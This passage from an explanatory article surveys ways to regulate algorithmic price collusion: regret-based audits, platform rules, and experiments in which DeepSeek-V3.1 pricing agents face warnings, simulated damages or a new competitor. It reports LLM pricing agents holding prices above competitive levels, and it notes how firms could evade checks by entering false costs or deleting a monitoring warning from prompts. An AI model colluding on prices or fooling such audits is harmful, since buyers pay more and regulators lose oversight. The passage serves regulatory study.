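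The linear example shows why this can force prices down. The best reply to a rival whose price averages p is 0.50 + 0.25p. Let h be the highest price that either seller keeps charging in the long run. Without regret, h must be a best reply to rival prices that average h or less, so h is at most 0.50 + 0.25h, and therefore at most 0.667. By the same argument, the lowest such price is at least 0.667. Both sellers therefore charge the competitive price, even though no auditor compared their programs.

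Markets with more complicated demand can have several correlated equilibria, some with higher prices than others. Hartline and colleagues count all of these equilibria as competitive, partly because sellers may have related information. For example, hotels all know that business travellers come during the week, so they can all raise their prices on Mondays without colluding.

Knowing that one seller passes the test tells a regulator little about the market price. The learner in an earlier section, whose rival set prices at random, would pass even though buyers paid far too much. But the rival would fail, because it earned 0.125 per round and could have earned almost 0.50 by pricing just below the learner.

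Breyer asked what a court could order a firm to do. Based on the audit, a court could also order it to charge the most profitable price given its rivals' current prices. But this would restrict some behaviour that most people would not call collusion. In Brown and MacKay's account, a slow seller charges 0.714 because it knows its faster rival will respond. At the rival's actual price, charging 0.67 would have earned the slow seller 0.002 more. Hartline considers such a seller uncompetitive and points out that it looks the same as one that charges too much out of ignorance.

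An incompetent seller could therefore fail the test with no rival involved. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, accept this because good pricing programs are widely available and a firm has no business reason to use a bad one. This argument is more convincing for a large online retailer than for a small shop with little sales data.

### Untested prices and unknown costs

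The 2024 audit requires every available price to have some chance of being chosen, so it cannot be used on a shop that always charges 2.99. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about prices the seller never tries. It assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price the seller did use, or would have sold to every buyer if the seller used no lower price.

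So a seller cannot pass the audit by never trying low prices. If the first seller in the example always charges 0.60, the auditor assumes that 0.55 would have sold to everyone, for a profit of 0.45 instead of 0.169. The rule can also be harsh on honest sellers that leave large gaps between their prices. But Hartline and colleagues prove that an audit cannot be more lenient about missing information and still reliably catch sellers with high regret.

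They also tested what happens when the auditor knows little about costs. They ran 100 simulations of a million rounds each with memoryless Q-learning sellers in the market with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The sellers mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, well above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The auditor's estimate of the first seller's regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor thought 0.30 was possible.

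Against a rival charging 0.65, a seller with a unit cost of 0.26 would maximise its profit by charging 0.60. High prices at a low cost therefore look like competitive prices at a high cost. The program had produced such prices after being given its true cost, but a seller could also produce them deliberately by entering a false one.

Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in each industry, and requiring software suppliers to record the costs that customers enter. This would help most where costs are mainly invoices for goods. For a hotel room or a flat, the relevant cost includes the lost chance of letting it to someone else later, which is hard to verify. Petrol stations' wholesale costs are easy to look up but change daily, and the audit assumes a constant cost.

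### Why a weaker standard fails

A regulator might prefer ordinary regret, which compares a seller's results only with those of the best single price. More programs could meet that standard, but sellers with high prices could meet it too.

Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the first seller can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than it would with any single price, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned 0.013 more if it had replaced 0.66 with 0.60 and kept the low price. Calibrated regret includes this missed gain because it is calculated separately for each price the seller charges.

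The weaker standard can fail even when neither seller has special knowledge of buyers. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues constructed a market in which one seller manipulates a common type of learner, such as exponential weights, into high prices. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and neither has ordinary regret in the long run. Hartline explains that, in games generally, an opponent can act one way until the learner's profit totals are large and then change, and the learner keeps relying on the outdated totals for a long time. A learner with no calibrated regret keeps a separate record for each action it takes, so it detects the change much sooner.

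Hartline, Wang and Zhang address a different question, what counts as competition, in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (July 2026). They study correlated equilibria in which no player does better than it would by always taking the same action. They call these information-value-free because a player gains nothing from what its own changing actions reveal about the others. Ordinary competitive prices always meet this condition.

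They prove that in some games, learners without calibrated regret stay well away from any such equilibrium, however long they play, if their opponent shifts only gradually towards better actions. The proof centres on an environment that changes halfway through. One action earns 0.5 per round in the first half and −1 in the second, while another earns −1 and then 1. A learner has to switch actions to avoid calibrated regret. Its choices then carry useful information about its environment, and it averages at least 0.25 per round, while no fixed action averages more than zero.

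Hartline and colleagues conclude that a law against every implicit exchange of information between programs would also prohibit competitive learning, and that regulators should judge outcomes instead. They also question whether the Bertrand-Nash price, which nearly all the experiments use as a benchmark, is the right standard for markets where algorithms learn. The result is a good argument against blanket bans, but the paper overstates how many exist by describing California's AB 325, which targets agreements and coercion, as a complete ban on algorithms. The proof also relies on specially constructed games. In the linear market above, the competitive price is the only correlated equilibrium, so the choice of standard makes no difference.

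### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

An online marketplace can make price cuts more attractive to sellers without examining their programs. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that show buyers more offers from sellers that lower their prices. Their simulations with Q-learning sellers suggested that such rules can help buyers, but that the marketplace may have to consider past prices and favour some sellers over others.

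If the marketplace always promotes the cheapest offer, a rival can still retaliate against a price cut by going lower in the next round and winning the promotion back. A rule that uses past prices to protect the first seller to cut its price weakens this retaliation. Banerjee's intermediary did this by letting sellers keep the buyers they had won.

Under the grim trigger from the first section, which punishes a price cut permanently, a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would profit from undercutting the monopoly price if the marketplace protected its sales for 19 rounds. If the punishment lasts only one round, two rounds of protection are enough. More patient sellers would need longer protection against permanent punishment.

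This approach requires much less information than an audit, since a marketplace already knows every seller's prices. But buyers may see fewer products, and sellers could raise prices first to qualify for a reward when they lower them again, or take turns winning it. The marketplace may also not want lower prices if it earns a commission on sales. The approach can't be used for petrol stations, because nobody controls which ones drivers see as they pass.

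### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra tested three interventions on language models in September 2026, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the usual two-seller market:

- A warning in the prompt told the models that the market was monitored.
- A simulated regulator deducted expected damages from each firm's profit. The deduction grew with the firm's accumulated overcharges and with the chance of detection, which was higher when prices were higher. The models saw only their reduced profits.
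- A third seller joined the market and charged random prices centred on the old competitive price of 1.47.

The table shows results for the profit prompt, with seven runs per intervention. The price index measures prices, not profit gain, and is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Intervention | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
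| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The last row uses a different benchmark because a third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38. The ranking is tentative because it comes from so few runs and only one model.

The warning would be the cheapest measure and the easiest to evade, since each firm writes its own prompts and could delete it. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was slightly higher when the warning was included (1.45, against 1.40 without it), though still below the competitive level.

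The third seller had the largest effect, but some of that was ordinary competition from an extra product. Garra also notes that prices below the competitive benchmark are not necessarily good. They could drive out firms that buyers would miss. To copy this intervention, a regulator would have to find or fund a real business with goods to sell.

Expected damages look more practical because they do not change the market's structure and worked without the models detecting them. Garra searched the models' plans for words such as "penalty" and found no clear sign that the models had detected the regulator. The models seem to have lowered their prices because high prices had become less profitable. A firm that knew the formula might try to get round it, for example by reporting higher costs.

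Some sellers also paid damages in markets that were competitive on average. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 3% below the competitive level over the last 50 rounds, but sellers still lost 1.6% of gross profit to penalties, compared with 4.7% with the profit prompt. The simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price, but a real one would have to estimate it from costs and demand. If it overestimated costs, it would charge too little in damages, for the same reason that Hartline's auditor passed sellers that should have failed.
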